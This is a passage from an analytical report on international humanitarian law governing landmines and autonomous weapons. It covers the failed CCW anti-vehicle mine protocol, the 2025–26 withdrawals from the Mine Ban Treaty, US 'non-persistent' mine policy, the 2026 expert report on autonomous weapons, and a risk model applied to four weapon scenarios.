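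The conditions also do not require the sensor to tell a tank from a bus, since a bus is a single target object too. The exemption may still be reasonable because a crew can check a small area shortly before firing, but this protection comes from the crew, not the five conditions. The convention does not apply to mines, so meeting the conditions would not change the legal position of a scattered anti-vehicle mine.

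### The anti-vehicle mine talks of 2001 to 2006

The United States and Denmark began trying in 2001 to add a protocol on anti-vehicle mines to the CCW, according to Arms Control Today's *Anti-Vehicle Mines Proposal Falters*. By 2006 the United States had 30 co-sponsors. In Arms Control Today's summary, they wanted to require all anti-vehicle mines outside marked perimeters to be detectable and to have both self-destruction and self-deactivation features. To be detectable, a mine would need to contain metal equivalent to 8 grammes of iron, enough for a metal detector to find it, according to Reaching Critical Will, which follows disarmament talks for civil society groups.

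The proposal would have let an army meet the requirement on active life either by marking a minefield or by using mines that expired, so it treated a timer as a substitute for keeping civilians out.

Article 36 criticised this approach in 2012, arguing that limiting how long mines stay active removes all risk of striking civilians only if civilians stay away during that time, which nobody can usually guarantee. The proposals did not require armies to exclude civilian vehicles outside the marked areas, so whether a minefield there was acceptable depended on whether the expected harm was judged proportionate. Article 36 warned that the same reasoning would permit armed systems that moved around and struck military and civilian vehicles at random, provided somebody had estimated the overall harm to be proportionate.

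Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munition, Anti-Vehicle Mine Limits Sought* names Belarus, China, Cuba, Pakistan and Russia as the governments that blocked the protocol. Pakistan insisted that it needed undetectable and long-lasting mines for its security. China said it would be costly and technically difficult to make mines detectable and fit them with mechanisms to limit their active life. Russia argued in a working paper published by the United Nations that anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines have different combat tasks, so similar standards on detectability and active life were not justified.

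The Russian argument has some merit, because an army may need to block a tank route for months. But the proposal would already have let the army use mines without timers in a marked area. Pakistan's point about detectability is harder to answer. A mine that enemy engineers cannot find is more useful in battle, but it is also more dangerous to deminers and drivers afterwards.

Russia also denied that anyone had shown anti-vehicle mines to be a "serious humanitarian threat". The US State Department had published a list of civilian deaths on 3 November 2006, shortly before the conference that was to decide the matter. Better evidence came later from yearly counts by GICHD and SIPRI, in which about half or more of the casualties were civilians.

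States parties to the CCW decide by consensus, as the Berlin research institute SWP (2006) noted, so five governments could block a protocol on anti-vehicle mines that more than thirty wanted. The coordinator of the 2006 talks had offered a compromise text, published by the United Nations, that listed detectability and active life as the most controversial issues. The review conference that November "failed to decide anything" on the mines, according to Reaching Critical Will, and the negotiations were not extended.

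Supporters then made a political declaration instead. The United Nations' *Declaration on Anti-Vehicle Mines* (2007) lists 25 states, including the United States, Britain, France, Israel and South Korea. They pledged not to use anti-vehicle mines outside marked areas unless the mines were detectable and had a built-in limit on their active life. DefenceTalk, a military news site, describes these as voluntary steps that each state would take as national policy. South Korea told the conference it had hoped for a legally binding protocol, according to the United Nations record.

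### Leaving the Mine Ban Treaty

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended that their countries leave the Mine Ban Treaty. They said that threats from Russia and Belarus had grown and that they wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice to potentially use new weapons systems and solutions" (quoted in Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April.

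Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that all five countries gave formal notice between 27 June and 20 August, each starting a six-month waiting period. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, and MAG, a mine-clearance charity, expected Finland to follow on 10 January 2026. Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February, and the treaty had 162 members by December 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

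The treaty never covered anti-vehicle mines, so these countries could have built defensive lines with them without leaving. But armies have often laid anti-personnel mines among anti-vehicle mines to stop enemy soldiers from removing them, and the withdrawals make this possible again. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce new mines.

The ministers promised to respect humanitarian law, including the protection of civilians. Tamar Gabelnick, director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, asked how Latvia could do so with a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets. Amended Protocol II, which still binds all five countries, provides part of the legal answer. It lets them choose between fenced minefields and mines that expire. This choice meant little while they were under a total ban, but whether an anti-personnel mine has a timer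 could now determine how they may use it.

Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and a country at war cannot withdraw. In December the other members rejected Ukraine's decision and called on it to keep working within the treaty. An exception for timed mines might have given Ukraine a lawful alternative, but Russia could also have cited it to justify continuing to make them. People would still have set the mines off by walking on them.

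### American policy on "non-persistent" mines

American policy has changed repeatedly since 1997. The Clinton administration aimed to join the treaty in 2006, but the Bush administration dropped that goal in 2004, according to Landmine Monitor. In 2014 the Obama administration halted the use of anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. The first Trump administration lifted that limit in 2020. In June 2022 the Biden administration again aligned policy outside Korea with key provisions of the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024).

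The Department of War's memorandum of 2 December 2025 replaced geographic rules with a rule based on a mine's built-in mechanisms. It defines persistent mines as those that "do not incorporate self-destruction mechanisms and self-deactivation features" and commits American forces to using only non-persistent ones. Regional commanders may authorise these mines "when necessary for mission success in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", and then notify the Secretary as soon as practicable.

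This definition depends on what a mine contains, so a mine whose timer and back-up both fail still counts as non-persistent, although it may remain dangerous for years. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, called an earlier version of the label "artificial" for this reason. It noted that the United States last produced the mines in 1997 and that their failure rates are now unpredictable. The memorandum requires the armed services to monitor the reliability of both mechanisms but sets no maximum failure rate for anti-vehicle mines.

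The label "non-persistent" also covers weapons as different as a mine that expires after four hours and one that lasts 30 days. The memorandum's duty to take precautions still applies, but the label makes it easy to overlook the danger a mine poses before its timer runs out.

The mines found near Shiraz in March 2026 were about three miles from an Iranian missile site, and experts thought they might have been meant to hinder mobile launchers, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. That would be a serious military purpose. But a vehicle triggers this type of mine by disturbing its magnetic field, according to CBS News, and the ICRC's experts concluded in 2001 that a civilian car or tractor would almost certainly set off a magnetic fuze.

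The memorandum called for a recommendation on a permanent policy within 90 days, or by early March. In a letter to the Secretary dated 3 April, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch was still asking what the current policy was. It also asked whether American forces had warned civilians and whether they had dropped anti-personnel mines together with the anti-vehicle ones.

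### Why governments answered differently

| Rule | Weapon without a built-in limit | Same weapon with a timer and back-up |
|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty: anti-personnel mines | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Mine Ban Treaty: anti-vehicle mines | Not covered | Not covered |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Unlawful | Exempt if it meets the other three conditions |
| 2006 declaration: detectable anti-vehicle mines | Only inside marked areas | Inside or outside marked areas |
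| US policy of December 2025: all mines | Not permitted | Permitted, for up to 30 days |

In 1997, the governments that wrote the Mine Ban Treaty did not accept that a timer was enough to protect civilians. Those that blocked the anti-vehicle mine protocol in 2006 had a nearly opposite reason: they thought compulsory timers would burden armies too much. The failure of the 2006 talks is therefore not evidence that states considered timers inadequate for anti-vehicle mines.

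Whether the law accepts built-in limits depends largely on whether a person or a vehicle sets off the weapon. Amended Protocol II accepted timers for anti-personnel mines in 1996, but most states banned those mines altogether soon afterwards. No treaty has rejected timers as inadequate for anti-vehicle weapons. This difference is easy to defend on a front line where every vehicle is military, but much harder on a road with buses, because a pressure mine cannot distinguish a bus from a troop carrier, just as an anti-personnel mine cannot distinguish a child from a soldier.

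Proven reliability has had little effect on whether the law accepts a weapon's built-in limits. Amended Protocol II sets the only detailed maximum failure rates, but they apply to anti-personnel mines, and the Mine Ban Treaty prohibits those mines however rarely their timers fail. Under the cluster munitions convention, a munition with twelve submunitions would be unlawful however reliably they self-destructed.

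None of these rules requires civilians to be absent while a weapon with a timer is active. The 2006 declaration requires marking for long-lasting mines, but an army could lay a detectable mine with a 48-hour timer on an unmarked road to a school without breaching the declaration. The army would still have to follow the general rules on precautions and proportionality, which protect children on a school bus there more than the declaration does.

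Military value best explains which limits states accept and keep. The five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty did so because they felt less safe, not because anti-personnel mines had become less dangerous to civilians. The CCW works by consensus, which gave the governments that most valued long-lasting anti-vehicle mines a veto. Supporters of the 1997 and 2008 bans avoided that veto by negotiating elsewhere, but China, Russia and the United States stayed out of both treaties. Amended Protocol II binds all three, but it requires built-in limits on anti-vehicle mines only if they are scattered, and then only as far as feasible.

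## What have states agreed about autonomous weapons, and does it cover mines?

On 4 September 2026, after three years of drafting, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report on autonomous weapons by consensus. It sets out elements that a future agreement could contain. It is not a treaty, and the experts had no mandate to negotiate one.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but argues that its definition of an autonomous weapon leaves key questions open. The definition matters for mines because the experts also discussed measures on how long a weapon may operate and how it stops, which would apply to mines if they are autonomous weapons.

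### A timer or an off-switch

In December 2025 the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) provisionally agreed that states should ensure autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

Because the clause uses "and/or", an army can comply by giving the weapon a remote off-switch, a built-in mechanism that ends its active period, or both. A mine with a 48-hour timer and no radio would therefore meet the clause, although nobody could switch it off if a school bus approached on the first day. If the clause used only "and", the army would need both features, and the American XM204 would probably fall short, because the Army has announced timers for it but no remote switch.

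Offering a choice makes practical sense because a missile that nobody can recall can still destroy itself after a miss, while a drone that its operator can call back may not need a self-destruct charge. Letting one feature replace the other does little harm if the weapon is active for only a few minutes, but it matters much more for a mine that lies on a road for weeks.

The December wording also has a gap, because "in a timely manner" applies to deactivation but not to the built-in mechanisms. Read literally, it allows a mine whose battery runs out after two years, since that counts as a self-deactivation mechanism. Only a separate limit on duration could rule out such a mine.

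The ICRC's own proposed rules call for human supervision and for timely deactivation "or, where necessary", self-destruction, which makes self-destruction the fallback. Under this wording, an army that relied on a timer alone would have to explain why nobody could switch the weapon off, which "and/or" would not require.

Delegations were still arguing about the clause on 1 September, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The United States objected to "timely" because humanitarian law does not set abstract time limits on weapons. Drawing on Amended Protocol II, it proposed that states take measures, "to the extent feasible", to neutralise or deactivate a weapon that no longer serves the military purpose for which they activated it.

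The American test would sometimes be stricter than a timer, since the army would have to deactivate the mines, if it could, as soon as the enemy column surrendered. But the test depends only on the army's purpose. If the column were still on its way when the school bus approached, the mines would still serve that purpose, and this clause would not require the army to deactivate them.

Ireland and others worried about long gaps between human judgements and their effects, and the United States offered a second clause in reply. It called for measures, again where feasible, to suspend or cancel an engagement, or to monitor the weapon and intervene. Separate clauses would be better than "and/or" in one respect, because an army could not satisfy the second merely by fitting a timer. The weak point is the word "feasible", because an army that had bought mines without a radio link could say that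 intervention was not feasible, even though its own purchase had made it so.

China proposed that developers build in deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed", which would leave much to the developer's discretion. Ukraine defended part of the list of measures by pointing to parallels in the 1907 Hague conventions. It may have been thinking of deactivation and self-destruction, since one of those conventions required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour.

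UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, lists at least three drafts between the December text and the final report, so the clause may have changed. On 1 September the United Arab Emirates and Sri Lanka both described it as covering timely deactivation or neutralisation, without mentioning "and/or". If that was the full wording, "timely" would apply to both methods, and a two-year battery would no longer be enough, though a 48-hour timer might be. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair did not single out this clause when he explained a revised draft two days later. It is unclear whether "and/or" survived into the adopted report, so the three options above are based on the December 2025 wording.

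### Limits on targets, duration and area

The experts had already concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). The December 2025 draft would also have limited the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself and restricted weapons to military objects. The text that delegations debated on 1 September included neither limit.

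| Limit | December 2025 draft | Text under debate on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Included | Included |
| Duration | Included | Included |
| Geographical scope | Included | Included |
| Number of engagements | Included | Deleted |
| Military objects only | Included | Deleted |

The ICRC pointed out to the session that the draft set no maximum area or period, so a commander could satisfy the limit on duration with 48 hours or 30 days. Even so, China wanted to keep only the reference to types of target, because it thought the lawfulness of a weapon's use depended on the circumstances of each battle. For pressure mines, this would keep the less useful limit, because an army can shorten a mine's active period but cannot make a pressure plate respond only to military vehicles.

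Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted to restore the limit on engagements, while Denmark welcomed its deletion. Norway argued that if somebody has to reauthorise the weapon after a certain number of engagements, the results are more likely to match what the commander intended. Ordinary mines explode once each, so an army can limit engagements only by laying fewer of them. A networked minefield could apply a more precise limit. For example, it could switch off after destroying three vehicles and stay off until an operator had checked whether the column was still coming.

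The ICRC was more concerned about the loss of the restriction to military objects, which it understood as a restriction to military objectives by nature. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to restore the restriction and to ban autonomous weapons that are "designed or used" to be triggered by people. Adding "or used" would avoid part of the dispute over what "designed" means in the Mine Ban Treaty.

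### Is a judgement before activation enough?

The chair proposed on 1 September that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with humanitarian law. Norway objected that this seemed to make it enough to determine compliance before activation. It accepted that this is sometimes enough, but argued that the duty of constant care can require people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. It wanted the text to say that people must remain able to act on their judgements, including any reassessment.

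Pakistan similarly argued that a state could meet the chair's requirement by judging in good faith that a weapon would comply with the law, yet have no ability to restrain the weapon afterwards. A commander who mines a road carefully and then withdraws is in this position. The argument is strong, but it is hard to reconcile with Pakistan's earlier insistence on long-lasting mines unless mines fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon.

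Singapore replied that being able to intervene throughout an operation would contradict the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway answered that it was not asking for constant control, only that people be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the time the law requires one. This is a good answer to Singapore's example, because the law can hardly require a fresh judgement in the last seconds before an interceptor hits a missile, but it may well require one during the three weeks that a mine lies on a road.

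Israel thought the chair's proposal already went too far, because it might require a human determination for each use. It said people could exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. The ICRC took a position between the two sides. It agreed that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but said people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

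The same dispute affected the word order. Belgium recalled that "human judgment and control" was a compromise for states that had wanted "meaningful human control". The adopted report reverses the order to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the older phrase might suggest ongoing human control over the weapon. Norway was sceptical, fearing the new order would weaken the human role.

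According to the United Nations transcript for 4 September, Türkiye said before the report's adoption that the phrase sets no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Norway did not ask for constant direct control either. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people must still be able to act when circumstances change.

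Russia told a preparatory meeting the following week that human control is important for complying with humanitarian law but that each state should decide its forms and methods, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said autonomous weapons could reduce harm. On this view, a government could decide that a timer gave it enough control over a mine.

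### Are mines autonomous weapons?

Under the adopted definition, a lethal autonomous weapon system combines one or more weapons with technological components "operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with lethal results, without an operator's intervention. The December draft did not name mines or exclude them.

On the day of adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded how the group understood this definition. He said that it depends on what a system can do, not on its primary function or intended purpose, and that the group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them. An army therefore could not avoid the definition by saying that an anti-vehicle mine is meant to stop vehicles and not to kill the people inside. By the same reasoning, the definition would cover a minefield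 like Spider if its software let it fire by itself, even if the operators always made the decision to fire themselves.

A second, more plausible argument for leaving mines out is that the definition does not cover a system that engages a specific group of targets chosen by the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack. The chair's example was a particular formation that those people have identified. A commander who mines a road to stop one armoured column could claim to have chosen such a group. But the chair added that a weapon is not excluded if people define only a class of targets and the system determines which objects within it to engage. This describes a pressure mine better, because the mine will fire at any sufficiently heavy vehicle, whether or not it belongs to the column.

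Ireland, supporting a concern raised by Brazil and Pakistan, had warned that this exclusion could become a loophole. It said that the longer a system operates, the less reliable the operator's assessment of the specific targets becomes, according to the United Nations transcript for 31 August. For example, mines may still be armed days after the column has taken another road.

Whether a pressure plate can "identify" and "select" a target depends on what those words mean. If a weapon identifies a target whenever a sensor reading matches a profile, even the simplest mine does so. This fits the ICRC's view that mines are rudimentary autonomous weapons. If identifying a tank means telling it apart from other heavy vehicles, a pressure mine cannot do it. Sauer counts mines that use sensors to find a target as autonomous weapons, but not those triggered by a tripwire.

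Sauer's distinction matches the ordinary meaning of "autonomous", but in a treaty it would oddly exempt the least discriminating mines from the new rules while covering a mine that could tell a tank from a bus. An army could avoid the rules by continuing to buy pressure mines. The case for excluding simple mines is that Amended Protocol II already regulates them, and that including them would revive the dispute that defeated the 2006 talks. But Amended Protocol II does not require hand-laid anti-vehicle mines to expire, so excluding them would leave a gap in the rules for the mines that endanger civilians longest.

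Newer minefields are easier to classify. Sari points out that earlier drafts required a weapon's components to be "functionally integrated", while "operating together" may also cover looser networks in which different sensors find and confirm the target. Mines that receive data from a drone or a roadside camera could therefore be part of a single autonomous weapon system, if the system can fire without an operator.

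The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, explicitly excludes mines. A mine could fit the directive's definition, which covers a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Sari 2026). Sari was still citing the January 2023 version in August 2026, so the Pentagon had apparently not replaced it by then.

This exclusion matters because the directive limits how long other autonomous weapons may operate. In an annotated copy of the 2023 version, Scharre (2023) concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". For American mines, the interim policy of December 2025 sets the limit at 30 days. The United States therefore covers mines and other autonomous weapons under separate domestic policies, but in Geneva it used the mine treaty as its model for deactivating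 autonomous weapons.

On the chair's reading, the definition clearly covers a mine that uses sensors to pick out tanks and fires by itself. There is a weaker but still reasonable case that it also covers a simple pressure mine. States could change this later, because the definition is without prejudice to future understandings, and the December draft mentioned the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Governments that depend on mines have a reason to ask for such an exclusion.

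### The Review Conference of November 2026

Many governments wanted to turn the report into a treaty quickly, although some thought it too weak. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It also regretted the loss of a paragraph that, in the December draft, would have had states refrain from manufacturing or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had.

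Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report does not fully reflect the progress in the talks but is a sufficient basis for negotiations. The ICRC reached a similar conclusion about the July draft and wanted negotiations in 2027. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Halfway through the CCW's Review Conference in November, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

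The CCW works by consensus, so a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument could not pass over members' objections. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the treaty's 128 members could not agree on one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. Türkiye had also said in September that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

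The conference instead extended the experts' drafting work until 2028, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). It left the experts to recommend whether the resulting text should be legally binding. They have two more years to settle whether a timer can replace an off-switch and whether any mines are exempt. Until states adopt something binding, an army that lays anti-vehicle mines must follow the existing mine rules and general humanitarian law, however the experts classify the weapon.

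## Does a weapon with these safeguards comply with humanitarian law?

Fences, warnings, timers, sensors and remote switches each reduce a different danger to civilians. An army will usually need several of them to comply with the law, and the right combination depends on the weapon and where it is used. Four wartime cases cover much of this range: a fenced minefield on a closed border, mines scattered on a road in use, a roadside mine with several sensors and a remote switch, and a flying munition that searches an area for enemy radars.

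Lawyers also disagree about what compliance involves. SIPRI found that states and experts read humanitarian law in two ways. Some think it regulates only effects, so an army may use any mix of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. Others think people must also make certain judgements themselves. The ICRC takes the second view. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to carry it out, and that machines may one day do it better.

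This dispute matters little for a simple mine because a pressure plate cannot analyse anything, so on either reading people have to do all the analysis before they leave. It matters more for a weapon that sorts targets by itself.

### A simple model of the risk

A rough formula shows how the safeguards fit together. It is only an illustration, not a legal test:

expected wrongful strikes ≈ r × (1 − w) × p × T

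- r is the number of civilian vehicles that would normally use the road each day.
- w is the share of them that warnings, fences or guards keep away.
- p is the chance that a civilian vehicle that does come sets off the weapon.
- T is the number of days the weapon stays active.

"Wrongful" here means only that the weapon hits a civilian vehicle. Whether anyone has broken the law is a separate matter.

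Suppose 40 civilian vehicles use a road each day, warnings keep 90 per cent of them away, and each of the rest has a 5 per cent chance of setting off a mine. If the mines stay active for two days, the expected number of wrongful strikes is 40 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.4, which means roughly a one in three chance of at least one. Over 365 days, the expected number is 73.

| Safeguard | Effect in the model | Main weakness |
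|---|---|---|
| Choosing a quieter road | Lowers r | Traffic may return |
| Warnings, fences and guards | Raise w | Some people come anyway |
| Better sensors | Lower p | Civilians next to a real target are still in danger |
| Timer | Limits T | Nobody can use it to end the danger early |
| Remote switch | Can shorten T, and lower p if somebody is watching the road | The enemy may jam it |
| Records | Shorten T after the fighting, by speeding up clearance | They protect few people while the fighting lasts |

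The terms are not independent. Over a year, families return and signs fall down, so r rises while w falls. If r averaged 80 and w averaged 0.5, the expected number of strikes for the year would be 730 instead of 73. In practice the count would stop rising once the mines ran out or drivers stopped using the road. Timers also fail. If 2 per cent of the two-day timers failed and those mines stayed live for 120 days, the average active period would be about 4.4 days and the expected number of strikes would more than double, to about 0.9.

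A low number does not by itself make an attack lawful, because each of the three main rules depends on something the formula leaves out.

Distinction depends on what the commander is attacking. If a commander mines a track that only villagers use, to keep them from their fields, the attack is unlawful even if the expected number of strikes is 0.01.

Proportionality depends on how many civilians an explosion would be expected to harm and what military advantage the army would gain. An expected 0.4 strikes on civilian vehicles puts far more people at risk if the vehicles are buses than if they are cars carrying only a driver. If the enemy column has already surrendered, the army gains no military advantage that could justify the risk in either case.

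The precautions a commander must take depend on the alternatives available. If the column is already in sight and a 4-hour timer would stop it just as well, the expected number falls from 0.4 to about 0.03. A commander who still chose the 48-hour timer would have failed to minimise civilian harm, even if 0.4 was not excessive.

An average can also leave out something the commander knows. If most of the 0.4 comes from one school bus that passes every morning, the commander can foresee who is likely to die and when.

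### A fenced minefield on a closed border

In this case an army has laid ordinary pressure mines by hand along a border closed to all traffic. It has fenced the strip, posted guards and recorded the position of every mine.

The mines cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor, but the safeguards should keep tractors away from them. The army has directed the mines against armoured vehicles that might cross the border, so their placement can meet the rule of distinction. The ICRC notes that armed forces already use barriers to keep civilians out of areas where autonomous weapons are active.

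Proportionality is also easy to satisfy while the fence and the guards are there. Suppose one civilian vehicle a month tries to cross, the guards stop 99 in 100, and any vehicle that gets through sets off a mine. The expected number of wrongful strikes is about 0.12 a year. If the guards leave and half the vehicles get through, it rises to about six.

A long active period can therefore be acceptable here, but only because people keep civilians away throughout. Amended Protocol II does not require the army to fence anti-vehicle mines. But if the commander judged the minefield lawful because of the fence and the guards, the army has to maintain them or keep civilians out some other way. An army that expects to lose control of the border has to plan for that when it lays the mines, for example by choosing mines that expire.

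Closing an area creates another risk for anyone who enters it. In its policy note *Targeting people* (2019), Article 36 discusses "work-arounds", in which an army deals with a weapon's limitations by changing its surroundings, for example by fencing a minefield. Article 36 warns that people inside a danger zone may be expected to show that they are not targets, although the burden of proof should be on the attacker. The note is mainly about weapons that target people, but Article 36 says many of its objections also apply to weapons that target objects.

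Suppose a family in a van breaks through the fence to escape shelling. Civilians don't lose their protection by entering a closed area, so the guards can't assume that anyone who ignores the fence is hostile. If there is doubt about whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is making an effective contribution to military action, Amended Protocol II requires an army to presume that it isn't. The treaty gives houses and schools as examples of such objects, and a family's van seems to qualify too. Guards who see the van have to try to stop it or guide it out, if they can do so without unreasonable danger to themselves.

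Under those conditions, this minefield complies with the law more clearly than any of the other three weapons, although its mines are the least sophisticated.

### Mines scattered on a road in use

Here a crew scatters mines from a distance onto a road that civilians use. The mines expire after 48 hours, and nobody can switch them off.

Under the rule of distinction, the crew must be able to direct the mines at a specific military objective, such as a stretch of road that an enemy column is about to use. If the mines are likely to spread well beyond that objective, for instance into a village beside the road, the method of delivery may be unlawful whatever the timer setting.

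Even if every mine lands on the road, any heavy vehicle can set one off. The ICRC would call the attack indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger the weapon. Forty civilian vehicles use the road each day, so the user could reasonably expect this unless the army closed the road. On this view, the timer cannot make the attack lawful.

The army has a better argument if the whole minefield counts as one attack, because the commander may then weigh a strike on a bus against the value of stopping the column. An expected 0.4 strikes might not be excessive if the column is an hour away and would otherwise overrun a town, but probably would be if the commander is only guessing that a column may come.

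The figure of 0.4 is also based on the assumption that warnings keep nine in ten drivers away. This is optimistic for mines scattered on enemy territory, where the crew cannot put up signs. Without warnings, the expected number is four.

The American mines that apparently fell near Shiraz in March 2026 may be a real example. The formula counts only vehicles, so it would leave out the deaths of people who, according to Iranian reports quoted by The War Zone, opened the devices. A commander who scatters mines near houses has to expect that some people will pick them up.

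In an April 2026 letter, Human Rights Watch asked for much of the information needed to judge such a case, including what steps American forces took to keep the mines out of populated areas, how they assessed possible harm to civilians, and what precautions they took against wide-area effects and mines that fail.

The answers matter because civilian casualties "do not necessarily reflect a violation" of humanitarian law, as the United States noted in its 2018 working paper. But the army usually holds most of the evidence of what its commanders expected, so if it stays silent, outsiders who see the harm cannot check the judgement behind it.

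This is the weakest of the four cases. The mines may well be lawful if the army closes the road for the 48 hours. If civilians keep using the road, the mines are unlawful on the ICRC's reading. On the more permissive reading, they are lawful only if the commander has strong evidence that the column is coming and no less harmful method or shorter timer would work.

### A roadside mine with sensors and a remote switch

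The mine in the third case fires only when several sensors together indicate a tank, and an operator can switch it off by radio. Suppose tests show that it fires at one civilian vehicle in 10,000. On the same road, with 40 civilian vehicles a day and no warnings, the expected number of wrongful strikes over 30 days is 0.12. This is less than a third of the figure for the scattered mines, although the sensor mine stays active 15 times as long.

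Tanks are military objectives by nature, so the target profile is unlikely to break the rule of distinction, but the error rate might. The ICRC says users have to understand how the time of day, the weather and enemy deception affect a weapon's sensors. It compares this with precision-guided bombs, whose users need to know whether the guidance relies on GPS or a laser before they can judge what jamming or smoke will do. A commander therefore needs evidence that the one-in-10,000 error rate holds on this road at this time of year, not just on a test range in summer.

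Better sensors help less with proportionality, because they do not protect civilians who are next to a tank, and the formula does not count them. The commander can reduce this danger by choosing a stretch of road where civilian vehicles are unlikely to be close to tanks, or by having an operator watch the road who can stop the mine from firing.

Because the switch makes it feasible to suspend the attack, the army has to assign someone to receive news and act on it. If it installs the switch but leaves the console unattended, it has not taken the precaution.

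Jensen's article supports the need for a switch or something like it, although he rejects any general requirement for human judgement. He writes that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, based on evidence they receive from outside or develop internally. He also accepts that some attacks, such as a missile in flight, cannot be stopped after launch. How his view applies to a mine depends on when its attack is "launched". If the launch happens when soldiers lay the mine, nobody needs to be able to stop the attack afterwards. If it happens only when a vehicle arrives, an ordinary pressure mine fails Jensen's requirement, because no new information can affect whether it fires. The sensor mine meets the requirement either way, as long as its link works.

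If such a mine has a safe fallback for jamming, good test data and an attentive operator, an army could lawfully use it on some roads where scattered mines would be unlawful. But being safer than a pressure mine is not enough. *Targeting people* argues that new weapons should be expected to improve armed forces' ability to act morally and legally, not merely to offset their own risks.

### A munition that searches for radars

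The fourth weapon is a loitering munition that searches an area for enemy radars and destroys itself if it finds none.

The closest real weapon is the Israeli Harpy. The manufacturer's brochure, IAI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". According to IAI's website, a crew can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. The self-destruction in this case is an assumption, since JAPCC's *The Juridical Landscape of Countering Unmanned Aircraft Systems* describes the Harpy as returning home if it finds nothing to attack.

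At least one government openly considers this use of autonomy acceptable. The *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists three uses of autonomous functions, including engaging specific targets that the commander "did not know of" when activating the weapon.

The munition has some legal advantages over a mine. Enemy military radars are military objectives by nature, and fewer civilian objects emit a similar signal than weigh enough to set off an anti-vehicle mine. The munition is also active for less time, since even the Harpy's nine hours are far fewer than the scattered mines' 48.

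But a mine endangers only the ground around it, which the engineers can inspect. A munition that searches for targets can strike anywhere in its search area, so the commander has to know what the whole area contains. A munition searching for enemy radars, for example, may also encounter radars used by airports, weather services and ships. Suppose there is one civilian radar for every 50 square kilometres, the munition would mistake 5 per cent of these for enemy radars, and it finds no real enemy radar. If it searches a square 10 km across, it encounters two civilian radars and has about a 10 per cent chance of attacking at least one. A square 50 km across has 25 times the area, so the munition encounters 50 civilian radars and the chance rises to about 92 per cent.

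A longer flight lets the munition search more ground and gives an enemy crew more time to move its radar next to a clinic, so the commander has to limit both the search area and the flight time.

A limit on the munition's range helps. Jensen quotes the writer Shelby Smith, who suggests that such limits could give people an element of control without constant monitoring. But a range limit only sets how far the munition can go. If there is a city within range, the commander has to confine the search to a smaller area outside it.

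Fences no longer help, because the munition flies over them. Warnings help little, because civilians who live near a military radar may not know what it is, and a warning precise enough to be useful could also prompt the radar's crew to switch it off. Nobody can tell which building to avoid from records of where the munition was launched.

Proportionality is harder to assess for the same reason. A commander laying a mine can count the houses beside one stretch of road, but a commander launching the munition has to consider where in the search area an enemy might put a radar and who lives near each of those places. In a desert or over open sea, there may be almost nobody nearby. In a town, there could be a radar on the roof of an apartment block, and the munition would identify it correctly and still kill the families underneath.

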